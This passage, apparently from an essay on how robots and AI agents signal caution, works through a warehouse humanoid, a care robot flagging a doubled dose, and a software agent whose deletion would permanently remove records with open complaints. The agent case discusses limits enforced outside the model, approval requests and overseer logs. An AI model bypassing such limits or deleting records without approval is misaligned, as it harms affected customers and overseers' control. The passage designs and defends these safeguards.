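| Show it only through the protective action | Bystanders and operators who can see the machine | Some protective actions are invisible or ambiguous. |
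| Show it only to overseers, through logs or internal measurements | Overseers | Someone beside the machine learns nothing. |
| Rely on certified safety functions and add no display | None, though it protects bystanders who aren't paying attention | The functions cover only the hazards that their designers expected. |

Pacchierotti and colleagues come close to the first position, since they recommend that a robot in a corridor always signal that it has detected a person. Pagliarani and colleagues lean towards the second. They want robots to communicate mainly through motion, adding lights or words only where the motion remains unclear, and they warn against using signals to make up for confusing movement.

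*R-BED* is closest to the third position. It calls for an ordered record of the information an agent retrieved, the tools it called and the approvals it received, but not for a display to people nearby. Agility Robotics' older robots, which worked behind barriers, fit the fourth. Digit 5 combines positions because it detects people through an onboard safety function and also signals with light and sound.

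None of these sources says that its own method is enough for every machine, and the positions are easy to combine.

### A warehouse humanoid at a blind corner

A humanoid robot carrying a bin and a worker are approaching the same corner from opposite sides, and neither can see the other. If the robot only takes protective action, she can't tell that it has done so until it comes into view, perhaps a metre away, and a log is useful only afterwards.

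A certified safety function has to provide most of the protection, because she may be looking at her phone. The robot should approach slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. It should also sound a chime that she can hear before either of them rounds the corner. If the robot walks at one metre per second and the chime starts three metres from the corner, she has about three seconds' warning.

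That chime would be scripted to sound at the corner, so the warehouse should teach workers that it means a heavy robot is coming, not that the robot has seen them. Alternatively, a fixed sensor on the far side of the corner could trigger the chime only when somebody was approaching. Workers would then have fewer chimes to tune out, but if the sensor broke, they would get no warning. Once the robot can see her, it should stop or step aside, and a light that turns on when it detects a person could confirm that it has registered her. This is one of the better cases for showing caution to everyone nearby, since the workers can learn the signals and have little reason to step in front of the robot just to make it yield.

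### A care robot handling medicine

A robot in a care home brings a resident her evening tablets, and the dose is twice what she took yesterday. The danger is in the tablets, so slow or gentle movement can't reveal it. If the robot pauses, she may think it is stuck.

Pagliarani and colleagues discuss a related case in which a humanoid hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. They tell designers to treat patients, visitors and staff as separate groups, and to use the more cautious limits when the robot can't tell which group someone belongs to. Separating people by group also makes sense in the tablet case. The nurse needs the details, such as "Tonight's dose is double yesterday's. Please check it before I hand it over," while the resident needs only to hear that a nurse is checking her tablets. Announcing the drug and dose aloud would reveal her treatment to everyone in the room,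 and might frighten her into refusing a dose that her doctor had increased on purpose.

The robot should also keep the tablets locked away until the nurse answers, so that its caution doesn't depend on anyone hearing the message. If it asked for a check on every dose, the nurse would soon approve the requests without reading them.

The home can't wait for outcomes to show whether the robot recognizes wrong doses. To show that fewer than one dose in 1,000 causes harm, the home would need about 3,000 doses without harm, which would take 150 days at 20 doses a day. A pharmacist could learn more in a week by loading wrong doses of harmless dummy tablets. If the robot caught all of 29 varied errors, she could be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 10 percent of errors like them. This test would be far from proving the robot safe, but it would measure recognition directly.

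### A software agent about to delete records

A company asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records. The agent's search also matches 37 customers with open complaints, and the deletion would be permanent. These customers have the most to lose, but they aren't watching the agent and couldn't respond to a display of caution. The display would be useful to the employee who gave the instruction and to whoever oversees the system.

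The employee should see one specific request, such as "This will permanently delete 4,212 records, including 37 with open complaints. Continue?" A general warning about deleting data would apply to every deletion, so it wouldn't show that the agent had noticed the complaints. Like the care robot, the agent should ask only when it matters, in this case before actions that are hard to undo.

The company also needs a limit that the agent can't bypass. *R-BED* requires limits on an agent's authority to be enforced outside the model. For example, the database could keep deleted records for 30 days, or refuse large deletions without a second person's approval. These measures work even if the agent hasn't recognized the danger.

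The company should test such a limit rather than assume it works. *R-BED* gives an invented example in which 12 of 40 failures cause harm without a control and 1 of 80 does with it. Based on the raw rates, 30 percent and 1.25 percent, the control appears to prevent 96 percent of the harm. A cautious comparison divides the highest plausible harm rate with the control by the lowest plausible rate without it. This gives 0.41, so the tests support a reduction of only about 59 percent.

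The best aid for the overseer here is a log of what the agent found, what it asked, who approved the deletion and what the database then did. The overseer can use it to check whether the agent asks more often when a deletion would do more damage. If the agent asks just as readily before deleting a temporary file, its requests are weak evidence that it has recognized the danger.
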